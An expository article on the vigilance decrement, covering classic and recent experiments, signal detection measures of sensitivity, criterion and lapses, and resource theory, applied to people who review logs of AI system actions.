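# The vigilance decrement in long review shifts, and how to count it when people oversee AI

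## What is the vigilance decrement, and how quickly does it set in?

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how often people detect rare targets as they spend longer on a task. Psychologists first found it in radar operators and have since looked for it in factory inspectors, baggage screeners, drivers and radiologists. People who check the outputs and actions of AI systems do similar work, reading through long runs of harmless items to catch the occasional one that matters.

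Vigilance has several technical meanings, some closer to wakefulness than to watching. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) define it as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events. They distinguish it from arousal, the bodily state of being awake and reactive. Arousal supports vigilance, but someone who is fully awake can still stop watching the right thing.

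### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. The operators had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the National Academies volume *Workload Transition*. In 1943 the Royal Air Force turned to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the operators' working conditions and then built a laboratory task that imitated them.

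Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the apparatus as a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one equal step each second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to report these double jumps. They came 12 times in 20 minutes, which at one step a second is about one movement in a hundred.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when some observers watched for two hours without a break, their detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly until the end. Shalev calls the early drop drastic, a word that fits better if one counts misses rather than detections, since missed signals let submarines through. An observer who catches 85 signals in 100 and later catches 75 has gone from 15 misses to 25, an increase of two thirds.

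Those figures are close to one of three early laboratory curves in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University. All three come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In the highest curve, detection falls from near 85 percent of signals to about 75 percent. In the other two, it falls to a little above 50 percent, from roughly 67 percent over two hours and from roughly 72 percent over 80 minutes.

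Mackworth also had some people watch for a single hour and others for two half-hours, with a rest between them that restored their detection. In another condition, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone after an hour. Instructing observers to be on high alert and expect more signals there made no difference.

### A reviewer and a queue

Suppose a reviewer must read 600 log entries, each recording one action by a software system, and report any that show harm. The event rate, which counts all entries whether harmful or not, is five a minute, so the queue lasts two hours. Twelve of the entries show harm. These are the targets, and their prevalence is 12 in 600, or 2 percent.

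The reviewer reports nine of the twelve harmful entries. Those nine are hits and the other three are misses, so the hit rate is 0.75 and the miss probability is 0.25. The reviewer also reports six of the 588 harmless entries, which are false alarms, at a rate of about 1 percent. A reviewer may miss a harmful entry because they are worse at telling harmful entries from harmless ones (lower sensitivity), because they want more evidence before reporting (a stricter criterion), or because they are not looking.

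A shift is the whole working period, including breaks, and a session is the unbroken work between two breaks. Time on task is the number of minutes since the reviewer's last break, so it returns to zero after each break, even in the sixth hour of a shift.

A hit rate of 0.75 over the full two hours doesn't show when the three misses happened. They might all fall in the second hour, or all in the first ten minutes. Finding a vigilance decrement requires computing the hit rate separately for successive parts of the session, and with only twelve targets, each part contains very few.

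People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in the first minutes of a session. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed observers a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was larger. The share of rows with a target ranged from 2 to 36 percent across conditions, and both hits and false alarms rose with it, according to *The vigilance decrement*. This prevalence effect sets the level of performance at the start of a session, and the vigilance decrement is any further decline as the session continues.

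### How far detection falls, and how fast

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. He first plotted every result against time but found no visible trend, because the studies began at such different levels. He then grouped them by starting level, in bands ten points wide, and drew a curve through each band by eye. After smoothing, the curves fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of that loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35 minutes.

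This is a useful rule of thumb, but the data behind it are rough, as Teichner acknowledged. Few experimenters had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, so he took the best score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes performance appear to decline even when it doesn't. On the other hand, many experimenters gave only one figure for each 20 or 30 minutes, which understates the decline by averaging over its steepest part. Participants had also usually practiced with much more frequent signals than in the real test, so part of the early drop may be people adjusting to how rare the targets were.

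The studies varied widely around that average. Detection rates fell by well over 10 percentage points in many of the 37 studies and by less in about as many. Teichner's data suggested no decline where observers had started with detection rates below 40 percent.

A steep early fall followed by a flatter stretch does recur in individual experiments. In *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, Bergum and Lehr (1963) had National Guard trainees watch a ring of 20 lamps that lit one after another and report when a lamp failed to light, which happened 24 times an hour. Trainees who worked alone detected fewer failures in the second half-hour than in the first, and stayed at the lower level through the third. The fall comes sooner under harder conditions. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* notes that Nuechterlein,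 Parasuraman and Jiang (1983) saw it begin within five minutes. The fall began with the first signal when Jerison (1963) had observers watch three displays at once.

Researchers often describe the shape with an exponential curve:

p(t) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−t/τ)

Here p(t) is the hit rate after t minutes on task, p0 is the hit rate at the start, p∞ is the level at which it settles, and e is about 2.718. The time constant τ (tau) is the number of minutes it takes for 63 percent of the eventual loss to happen. For a reviewer with p0 = 0.85, p∞ = 0.75 and τ = 20, the hit rate is 0.81 after ten minutes, 0.77 after thirty and just under 0.76 after an hour, and it barely changes in the second hour.

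Teichner's figures give only a rough estimate of τ. If half of the loss has happened at 15 minutes, τ is about 22 minutes, but if 95 percent of it has happened at 35 minutes, τ is about 12. Some data also don't show this curve. In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, a study of nearly 600 people, hits fell across blocks with a clear linear trend. This result does little to settle the shape, because a straight line and the early part of an exponential are hard to tell apart over a short session. It does mean that we shouldn't assume a plateau in a task where nobody has looked for one.

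### Groups and individuals

The exponential curve describes averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individual records rarely follow it. This is partly because averaging hides sudden drops. If one person's detection falls abruptly at minute 8, another's at minute 15 and another's at minute 25, the average over many such people declines smoothly, even though no individual's detection did.

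People differ in whether their performance declines, as well as when. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, average performance fell during the watch, yet between one third and two thirds of the participants improved from the first block to the third. Chance must account for some of this. If every reviewer's true hit rate fell from 0.85 to 0.75 and each block held ten targets, about one in five reviewers would still score better in the later block by chance, and another one in five would score the same.

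Chance is a weaker explanation when each person makes many responses. *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue* covers 332 people who took a 20-minute test of reaction speed. The task differs from spotting rare targets, but it shows clearly how much people vary. On average, participants were 14.2 percent slower in the last four minutes than in the first four. The worst performer slowed by 101.4 percent, and the best sped up by 12.9 percent.

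On some tasks, people differ much less in whether they get worse. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, 24 of 25 people declined on the dynamic version of the task. On the static version, the group improved over time and only one person got worse. A reviewer's own record is therefore a better guide than the group curve, if it contains enough targets to be meaningful.

### Sessions without a decline

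Some experiments with long sessions have found little or no decrement. In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977), 48 male students watched a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours. Each group monitored 4, 8 or 16 aircraft. The signal was an altitude reading of 999, which appeared ten times each half-hour and stayed on the screen for up to a minute. The students missed one of the 1,920 signals.

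With 4 or 8 aircraft, response times did not lengthen either. With 16 they did, mainly because the slowest responses grew slower while the fastest barely changed. That pattern suggests occasional lapses, when the observer is not processing the display. A lapse of a few seconds does not lower the hit rate if the target is still there afterwards, but the observer can miss a brief target like Mackworth's double jump. An entry in a review queue is more like the 999, because it stays there until the reviewer clicks past it.

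Other studies of complicated displays have had conflicting results. In the 1960s Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decrement. Howell, Johnston and Goldstein found that the average time to detect a change among 32 symbols rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes when changes were infrequent. Thackray and colleagues discuss both results and treat the question as open. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* describes a more recent experiment, with a task that depended more on thinking than on perception. Lapses and a growing tendency to guess "no" had only a modest influence on what observers reported, which adds to the evidence for small effects.

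### What makes the fall steeper or flatter

Salience, or how easily a target stands out, has perhaps the clearest influence on the decrement. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, measured how well people could tell two visual stimuli apart, then gave three groups of ten a long watch at different levels of difficulty. The group that could tell the stimuli apart 90 percent of the time showed no decline, while the group at 75 percent declined sharply. The group at 60 percent declined less sharply, perhaps because its performance had less room to fall. Signal duration has a similar effect. When Baker (1963) used pauses in a sweeping clock hand as the signal, pauses of 0.6 and 0.8 seconds produced losses not far outside the ordinary range in Teichner's analysis, while shorter pauses produced very large ones.

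The evidence on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, is more mixed. Earlier experiments generally found a steeper decline when observers had to compare each item with a remembered standard than when everything they needed was on screen. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, suspected that timing was responsible, since comparisons from memory take longer. They adjusted the display time to suit each participant, then had participants judge pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes, at 30 pairs a minute, with one target in every 30 pairs. Detection fell equally in the group that had to compare from memory and the group that did not.

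When the same researchers applied a common rule that counts any response slower than 1.5 seconds as a miss, the memory group scored lower because the memory demand had slowed its responses. Its decline was still no steeper. For a reviewer who compares each item with a long written policy, this suggests that the time allowed per item deserves as much attention as the policy's length.

Task demand, defined more loosely, can still produce a decline. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* describes a test in which people respond to frequent items and hold back on rare ones. Accuracy on the rare items fell from 0.59 to 0.50 over four blocks in the demanding version, but stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 in the easier one.

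People tend to detect more signals when listening than when watching, and their detection declines less over time. Much of this advantage seems to come from being unable to look away from a sound. Hatfield and Loeb (1968) found that visual detection rose to the level of auditory detection when observers were so closely tied to the display that they could not avoid the stimulus. Reece describes one such arrangement, in which observers judged the brightness of a light through eyelids taped shut. Reading text on a screen lacks this advantage because readers can look away.

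Pace is the feature that an employer can change most easily. In an experiment by Jerison and Pickett (1964), observers watched a bar of light for 80 minutes and had to report 15 unusually long deflections. At five events a minute, they detected about 90 percent, and their detection rate did not decline over the session. In a much faster stream, they detected about 30 percent, and the rate did decline. But the faster stream had the same number of signals among many more harmless events, so prevalence also fell, from 3.7 to 0.6 percent. Reece rightly objects that the loss can't be attributed to event rate alone. Later experimenters who equalised prevalence still found poorer detection at faster rates. In data from Taub and Osborne (1968), which Reece considers more reliable, a faster stream lowered detection throughout the session but did not make it decline more steeply.

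A slow, regular stream also gives people time to rest between events. At five evenly spaced events a minute, an observer has nearly 12 seconds between events, compared with under two at thirty a minute. When Scerbo and his colleagues made the timing irregular, observers had to watch continuously, and detection got worse. Scerbo, Greenwald and Sawin (1993) let people control the pace themselves, which Hemmerich and colleagues list among the changes that can improve performance.

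## Do tired observers see less, report less or stop looking?

Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 90 to 81 percent over a session. The cause could be lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or more frequent lapses. You can't tell which from hits alone, yet Hemmerich and colleagues point out that most vigilance experiments still rely on hit rates, accuracy or response times. Signal detection theory also uses false alarms, which makes it possible to tell a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Lapses are harder to isolate, and researchers have only recently found a way to do it.

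### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that every item gives the observer some amount of evidence, which for a log reviewer is how suspicious an entry looks. Harmful entries look more suspicious on average, but entries vary, and so does the reviewer's reading of them, so some harmless entries look worse than some harmful ones. On a graph, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless entries and one for harmful entries. The reviewer picks a cutoff and reports everything above it. Harmful entries above the cutoff are hits, and harmless entries above it are false alarms.

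Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. At zero it favours neither answer, and a positive value means that the reviewer demands more evidence. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

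The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A reviewer who reports 90 percent of harmful entries and 10 percent of harmless ones therefore has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0.

If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to report, so that c rises to 0.4 while d′ stays the same, then z(H) = d′/2 − c = 0.88, or 81 percent hits, and z(F) = −d′/2 − c = −1.68, or 4.6 percent false alarms. A pure loss of sensitivity that also lowers hits to 81 percent would instead raise false alarms to 19 percent. In a queue with 588 harmless entries, the reviewer's false alarms would fall from 59 to 27 with greater reluctance but rise to 111 with the loss of sensitivity.

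Lapses are harder to identify from d′ and c. If the reviewer clicks past a tenth of the entries without reading them, hits and false alarms both fall by a tenth. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, even though the reviewer's sensitivity and criterion haven't changed on the entries they did read.

| What changes | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
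| Nothing | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 81% | 4.6% | 2.56 | 0.40 |
| Lower sensitivity | 81% | 19% | 1.76 | 0 |
| Lapses on a tenth of entries | 81% | 9% | 2.22 | 0.23 |

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and real targets may break that assumption. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport security officers inspect images of bags, sometimes deciding as usual and sometimes under an instruction to report more readily. Their d′ came out lower under the second instruction, although it should not depend on the criterion at all. A possible reason is that prohibited items range from obvious to well hidden, so the evidence for them varies more than the evidence from harmless bags. A measure that allows for this did stay constant:

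d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

The ratio s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the target curve. The researchers set it at 0.6, and a second experiment with 124 officers suggested 0.5. This matters for the vigilance decrement because observers often become stricter about reporting a target during a session. With s at 0.6, a shift that lowers z(F) by 0.4 lowers z(H) by only 0.24, so d′ rises by 0.16 and can hide a real loss of sensitivity.

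### Two conflicting results from 1963

Early vigilance researchers mostly ignored false alarms, or treated them as guesses and lowered the hit rate to correct for lucky guesses. *The vigilance decrement* recounts how the psychologist Donald Broadbent challenged this at a symposium in 1961. His colleague Colquhoun had noticed that false reports sometimes rose and fell with correct ones, as they would if the criterion were shifting. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory then ran experiments with lights and sounds in which observers also rated their confidence. They concluded in 1963 that the criterion became stricter with time on task, while d′ didn't change. But the hit rate in that study didn't decline, so there was no decrement for the stricter criterion to explain.

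Jane Mackworth and Taylor published the opposite result in the same year. Their observers watched for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand. Sensitivity fell as the session went on, even when observers knew how the pauses were distributed. It also fell in a forced-choice version, where observers always had to pick one of the alternatives, so reluctance to report couldn't explain the drop. This is strong evidence for a real loss of sensitivity, at least on this task.

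Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965, with a flash every 3.5 seconds. Observers had to decide whether each flash was one of the slightly brighter ones and whether they were sure. Again, d′ did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity declines only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. But Mackworth and Taylor had found a decline in both easy and hard versions of their task, with d′ from 1 to 3, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

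Also in 1963, Jerison and Pickett raised the possibility that observers sometimes decide not to attend to the display at all. Someone who looks away, dozes or daydreams makes fewer hits and fewer false alarms during the lapse, as in the last row of the table. Most researchers kept arguing about d′ and the criterion, and few could measure lapses separately.

John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence twice. In 1970 he and Kristofferson listed more than ten studies in which d′ held steady. But Mackworth and Taylor, together or separately, had found a decline five more times with the pausing clock hand. Mackworth's later experiments helped explain the disagreement. When the targets were brighter flashes, d′ fell if the flashes came quickly and held steady if they came slowly. It also fell with the pausing hand, but not with a jumping hand like the one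 in the original clock test.

By 1977 Swets had about 30 more studies to draw on, roughly half from industry. He concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter with time. This shift nearly always explained some of the decline in hits, and often all of it. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20 percent.

### When sensitivity falls

Raja Parasuraman and Davies looked for what the tasks with falling sensitivity (d′) had in common. They sorted vigilance tasks by sense (vision or hearing), number of sources, event rate and type of comparison. They called a task successive if it required comparison with a remembered standard, and simultaneous if it did not. *The vigilance decrement* reports that they found declines in sensitivity only in successive tasks with a high event rate (at least one event every 2.5 seconds), and not always in those.

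Parasuraman tested the idea in 1979 with sounds played at either 15 or 30 a minute. In the simultaneous task, people listened to bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone. In the successive task, every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder. Each group worked for three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, which suggests that each adopted a stricter criterion, but d′ declined only in the fast successive task. In a second experiment, with three visual tasks, d′ again fell only when people had to compare what they saw with something held in memory.

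The reason may instead be that observers became used to the repeated tones, rather than anything to do with memory. A slightly louder tone closely resembles the tones around it, while a tone inside a burst of noise does not resemble plain noise. In either case, the taxonomy gives little reason to expect reviewers to lose sensitivity at five entries a minute.

In 1995 See and colleagues published a meta-analysis that made sensitivity losses look much more common. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies dated 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they calculated an effect size by dividing the drop in sensitivity from the first period to the last by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The great majority of conditions showed a decline. The mean effect size was 0.73, but some very large effects pulled it above the median of 0.55. These standardized figures don't translate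 directly into a number of missed targets.

The analysis also distinguished sensory tasks, where the target differs physically, from cognitive tasks, where people judge symbols such as digits. For sensory comparisons against memory, the predicted effect rose from near zero at five events a minute to about 1.0 at sixty. For simultaneous comparisons of symbols, it rose to about 0.5. For symbols compared against memory, which is closest to checking log entries against a policy, a faster pace went with a slightly smaller effect. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on the special role of memory. In that experiment, 30 adults compared lines both simultaneously and against memory, with the two tasks matched for difficulty at a d′ of 2.0. Overall accuracy fell from 91 to 89 percent after the first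 quarter, to a similar extent in both tasks. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people made more false alarms in the simultaneous task. False alarms in that task also rose from 2.6 percent in the first quarter to 3.6 percent in the second, which a stricter criterion can't explain.

### When there are almost no false alarms

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of the sensitivity losses in modern studies were an artefact. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. But modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that observers make almost no false alarms, even at the start. The hit rate can then fall while the false alarm rate barely changes, which lowers the calculated d′ even if sensitivity stays the same.

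Suppose the reviewer sees 294 harmless entries in each hour and reports none of them, while hits fall from 90 to 81 percent. A false-alarm rate of zero has no usable z value, so analysts commonly add half a false alarm to the count and one to the total number of harmless entries. This gives a rate of 0.17 percent and a z of −2.93 in both hours, and the calculated d′ falls from 4.21 to 3.81. If the true cause was a rise of 0.4 in the criterion, c, the calculation wrongly shows a 0.4 loss of sensitivity and a rise of only 0.2 in c.

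Thomson and colleagues then designed a task with more false alarms. People watched a stream of words online for 12 minutes and responded to any four-legged animal. For one group, the other words all named ordinary objects. For the other group, some named animals without four legs, and these lures were as common as the targets. When the researchers counted all responses, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become stricter. The loss of sensitivity disappeared when they compared only targets with lures, but the stricter criterion remained.

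Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson*, replied that the experiment could not support such a broad conclusion. The standard formulas describe a choice between two kinds of item, but lures add a third, so an observer may use two cutoffs, one between objects and lures and another between lures and targets. Fraulini and colleagues also argued that the many ordinary words could still have drained the capacity people needed to tell targets from lures. They doubted that a short task, done online wherever participants liked, was comparable to a laboratory vigilance task.

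Fraulini and colleagues accept that very low false alarm rates distort d′, but their best point is that these rates also distort measures of the criterion, as the half-sized change in c above illustrates. Such data can therefore neither prove nor rule out a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues' objection still holds, though, because they were criticizing studies that had inferred a loss from such data.

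Later evidence mostly supports the objection. Luna and colleagues (2021) looked at a large set of results from one attention task and found that sensitivity declined only among people whose false alarm rate had started near zero. *The vigilance decrement* also describes simulations by McCarley and colleagues in which A′, a popular alternative to d′, declined whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity was constant. A measure with the half-count correction performed much better in their simulations, so the seriousness of the problem depends on the measure used.

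The objection does not apply to every case. Mackworth and Taylor's observers made many false alarms in most conditions, and their forced-choice result did not depend on a criterion. The average effect in See and colleagues' meta-analysis is harder to interpret, because lapses and near-zero false-alarm rates could both have inflated it.

### Measuring lapses

Hits and false alarms supply two numbers, which is enough to calculate d′ and c but not to estimate lapses as well. McCarley and Yamani's solution was to vary how obvious the targets were. Plotting the share of items that people report against the strength of the evidence gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* gives an equation for this kind of model:

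P(report) = (1 − λ) × Φ[(x − κ)/τ] + λg

Here x is the strength of the evidence in the item, κ is the observer's cutoff, and τ is the observer's internal noise. Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of items that the observer meets during a lapse, and g is the chance that the observer reports a target during a lapse.

Each kind of change affects a different part of the curve. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve to the right, because people need stronger evidence before they report. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. More lapses lower the top, where targets are so obvious that any attentive observer would report them. The guess rate affects the bottom. If a reviewer would normally catch a harmful entry 99.9 percent of the time, raising the criterion by 0.4 reduces that to 99.6 percent, but lapses on a tenth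 of entries reduce it to about 90 percent.

McCarley and Yamani (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, fitted psychometric curves to data from 99 people who spent 20 minutes judging whether the gap between two dots exceeded a set size. Targets are too rare to give a reliable curve for each person in a few minutes, so the analysis pooled data across people while allowing them to differ. Between the first and last four minutes, the criterion became stricter, sensitivity fell and lapses became more frequent. They published the results the following year as *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*.

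The loss of sensitivity has proved hard to reproduce. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to 553 people who had judged the direction of arrows and reported any arrow that was slightly out of place. The criterion and the lapse rate changed markedly, but sensitivity did not. They suggested that people in the dot task had to remember the standard gap, and that this memory, not their perception, had become less precise.

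In *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023) ran two online experiments with the dot task, with 102 and 192 people. They found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*.

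The clearest evidence against a loss of sensitivity comes from *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint covering 356 people. The researchers embedded the dots in moving visual noise and showed 40 displays a minute, which should have made a loss more likely, but they found decisive evidence that sensitivity did not fall. They also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss to an unsuitable statistical model. Several of these studies share authors and a task, so they are not fully independent, but another group's results from the arrow task agree with them.

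### Reading, numbers and recent results

These experiments used dots and arrows, whereas a reviewer has to interpret entries. The task in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* is somewhat closer to review. The analysis covered 180 people who imagined they were watching a network for malicious activity. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether the set came from normal activity, which averaged 490, or malicious activity, which averaged 510. The test lasted 12 minutes, and 20 percent of the displays were targets.

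The estimated lapse rate rose from 5 percent in the first four minutes to 7 percent in the last four. The average, about 6 percent, is close to how often people in an earlier experiment said, when asked, that they were completely off task. But the observed hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, which was within the margin of error. People's judgments became slightly more accurate on the displays they attended to, which partly offset the lapses. The estimated chance of reporting a target during a lapse was 70 percent early on and 56 percent later. That seems high for someone who isn't paying attention and has to press a key to report, so the "lapses" may include careless responses as well as true lapses of attention.

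The criterion did not change. The researchers suggest this was because they had told participants that normal values generally lay below 500 and malicious ones above it, so participants did not have to learn a cutoff from experience or remember what one looked like.

Other digit tasks, with rarer targets, have produced much larger declines. Claypoole and colleagues (2019) used targets that made up 2 percent of items or fewer, and found that the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. Warm and colleagues (1984) used a prevalence of 10 percent or lower, and in several versions of their task the hit rate fell by at least 10 points from the first 20 minutes to the second. The tasks differed in other ways too, but it would be unwise to apply the small effect found at 20 percent prevalence to a queue where only 2 percent of entries are harmful.

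In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) proposed another way to avoid having too few false alarms. In their recommended task, people watch a stream of images and respond to those that stay on the screen slightly longer than the others. Detection declines within three minutes, so researchers can repeat the measurement many times in one visit. False alarms are usually rare in this task too, but researchers could make them more common by changing the instructions, the rewards or the share of longer images.

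In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) used a version in which people had to classify every image as short or long, so a missing response was a sign of a lapse. Over blocks of about five minutes, both hits and false alarms declined. The criterion rose by about 0.07 per block, while d′ did not change significantly. At that rate, the criterion would take half an hour to rise by 0.4, as it does in the worked example. Missing responses also became more common, but they were not the main reason for the shift. The design can't catch every lapse, because nine images in ten were short, and someone who had stopped paying attention and kept pressing "short" would look like an observer with a stricter criterion.

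### What an employer can change

If reviewers are catching less because their criterion has become stricter, an instruction to relax it may be enough. The officers in the study by Sterchi and colleagues changed their criterion when asked, and their eye movements indicated that the instruction affected their decisions rather than their search of the image. The instruction has to be about the criterion, though, since Norman Mackworth's general instructions to be alert did not help. Feedback on performance did reduce or remove the decrement in his experiments. The stable criterion in the network task suggests that a written boundary between harmful and harmless entries may also help.

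The price of a more lenient criterion is more false alarms, and whether it is worth paying depends on prevalence and costs. In signal detection theory, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

where p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. With a prevalence of 2 percent, a d′ of 2.56 and equal costs, the best c is 1.52. A reviewer who adopted it would make about 9 errors in the 600-entry queue, compared with 60 at a c of 0, but would catch only 41 percent of the harmful entries. If a miss is 49 times as costly as a false alarm, the best c is 0. Reviewers who drift towards a strict criterion may therefore be responding sensibly to how rare the targets are, and to an employer who has never told them how much worse a miss is.

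Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supports part of this explanation. Observers tended to report too many targets at first, then came closer to the true number. Craig saw this as a result of poor training, according to Fraulini and colleagues. If so, practice with harmful entries at their real prevalence might remove the decline within a session. But it could do this by making reviewers strict about what they flag from the first minute, which would not catch any more harmful entries.

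A more lenient criterion doesn't help reviewers catch problems in entries they haven't read. Employers can check for such lapses by seeding the work stream with test items, known targets that any attentive reviewer would recognise. If reviewers miss these more often late in a session, a stricter criterion is unlikely to be the reason. Distinguishing a lapse rate of 5 percent from one of 7 percent with reasonable confidence takes roughly 2,200 test items in each period. Detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent takes about 140 in each period, which a team could collect by pooling its reviewers' sessions.

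## Why does detection decline: exhausted resources, boredom or a change of priorities?

Reviewers who grow stricter and lapse more often may be running out of some mental capacity, may be bored, or may have come to feel that the work deserves less attention. Psychologists have theories based on each possibility, and these lead to different advice. For example, an exhausted reviewer needs easier work, but a bored one might do better with harder work.

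### Resource depletion

For decades psychologists thought watching for rare signals was dull but easy, and blamed the vigilance decrement on falling arousal. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that the work is demanding and causes the decrement by depleting mental resources.

On the resource account, every judgment draws on a limited stock of information-processing resources. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, describe these resources as reservoirs of energy that people can't refill in the time available. Any item might be a target, so the observer has to judge every one and never gets a long enough pause to recover.

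Harder or faster tasks should therefore produce a steeper decline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer starts with 100 units of the resource, uses 5 a minute and recovers 3. The reviewer will be down to 50 units after 25 minutes. At twice the pace, the reviewer uses 10 units a minute and reaches 50 after about 7 minutes. At half the pace, the reviewer uses 2.5 units a minute, which is less than they recover, so they never run down. This would explain why Jerison and Pickett's observers held steady at five events a minute but not in a much faster stream. However, nobody has found a unit for measuring the resource.

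Helton and Russell (2015) use "resource" to mean the specific executive resources that let people hold information in mind and direct their own thinking. They reject some critics' reading of it as a kind of general willpower.

#### Workload and stress

Part of the evidence comes from asking people how the work felt. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, a picture of a "part" appeared for a fifth of a second, showing a large dot between two small ones. One part in twenty was damaged, meaning that one small dot was 1.5 centimetres from the large dot instead of 1 centimetre.

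Afterwards, half of the student inspectors rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their average was towards the upper end of the scale, and well above the ratings other students gave to sorting playing cards. The remaining inspectors completed a stress questionnaire before and after the session. They finished more distressed than the questionnaire's norm, and more worried about their performance than at the start.

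These results show that the students found the job unpleasant and tiring, but the comparison is biased toward the theory. The card sorting lasted four minutes and the inspection 50, so some of the difference in workload may come from length alone. The inspectors also scored below the norm on task engagement, which combines energy, motivation and concentration. One would expect this if they had become bored.

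#### Blood flow in the brain

People also give these ratings after the session, so Warm and his colleagues looked for a physical measure they could follow minute by minute. They used ultrasound sensors in a headband to track the speed of blood through the main artery on each side of the brain. Active brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and speeds up the flow.

In a 1998 experiment by Mayleben and colleagues, people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. Some looked for pairs in which one line was slightly taller than the other. Others looked for pairs in which both lines were taller than usual, which meant comparing them with a remembered standard. Pilot tests had matched the two tasks for difficulty. Detection and blood flow both declined over the session, and blood flow was higher overall in the memory task. Blood flow stayed level in people who looked at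 the same lines without a task. The 2013 review *Neuroergonomics* treats that comparison as critical, because a general loss of arousal should have slowed blood flow in the idle viewers too.

Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) then tried to spare people the effort of watching constantly for aircraft on a collision course. Observers monitored a display that changed 30 times a minute for 40 minutes, and some heard the word "look" when a collision was due within the next five displays. Detection did not decline with perfectly reliable cues. It declined when the cues were 80 percent reliable, more when they were 40 percent reliable, and most with no cues. Blood flow on the right side of the brain declined in the same order when the aircraft were faint. When the aircraft were easy to see, it declined by a similar amount with or without cues, as did blood flow on the left side whether the aircraft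 were faint or easy to see. The researchers suggest that these differences appear only when a task is demanding enough, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

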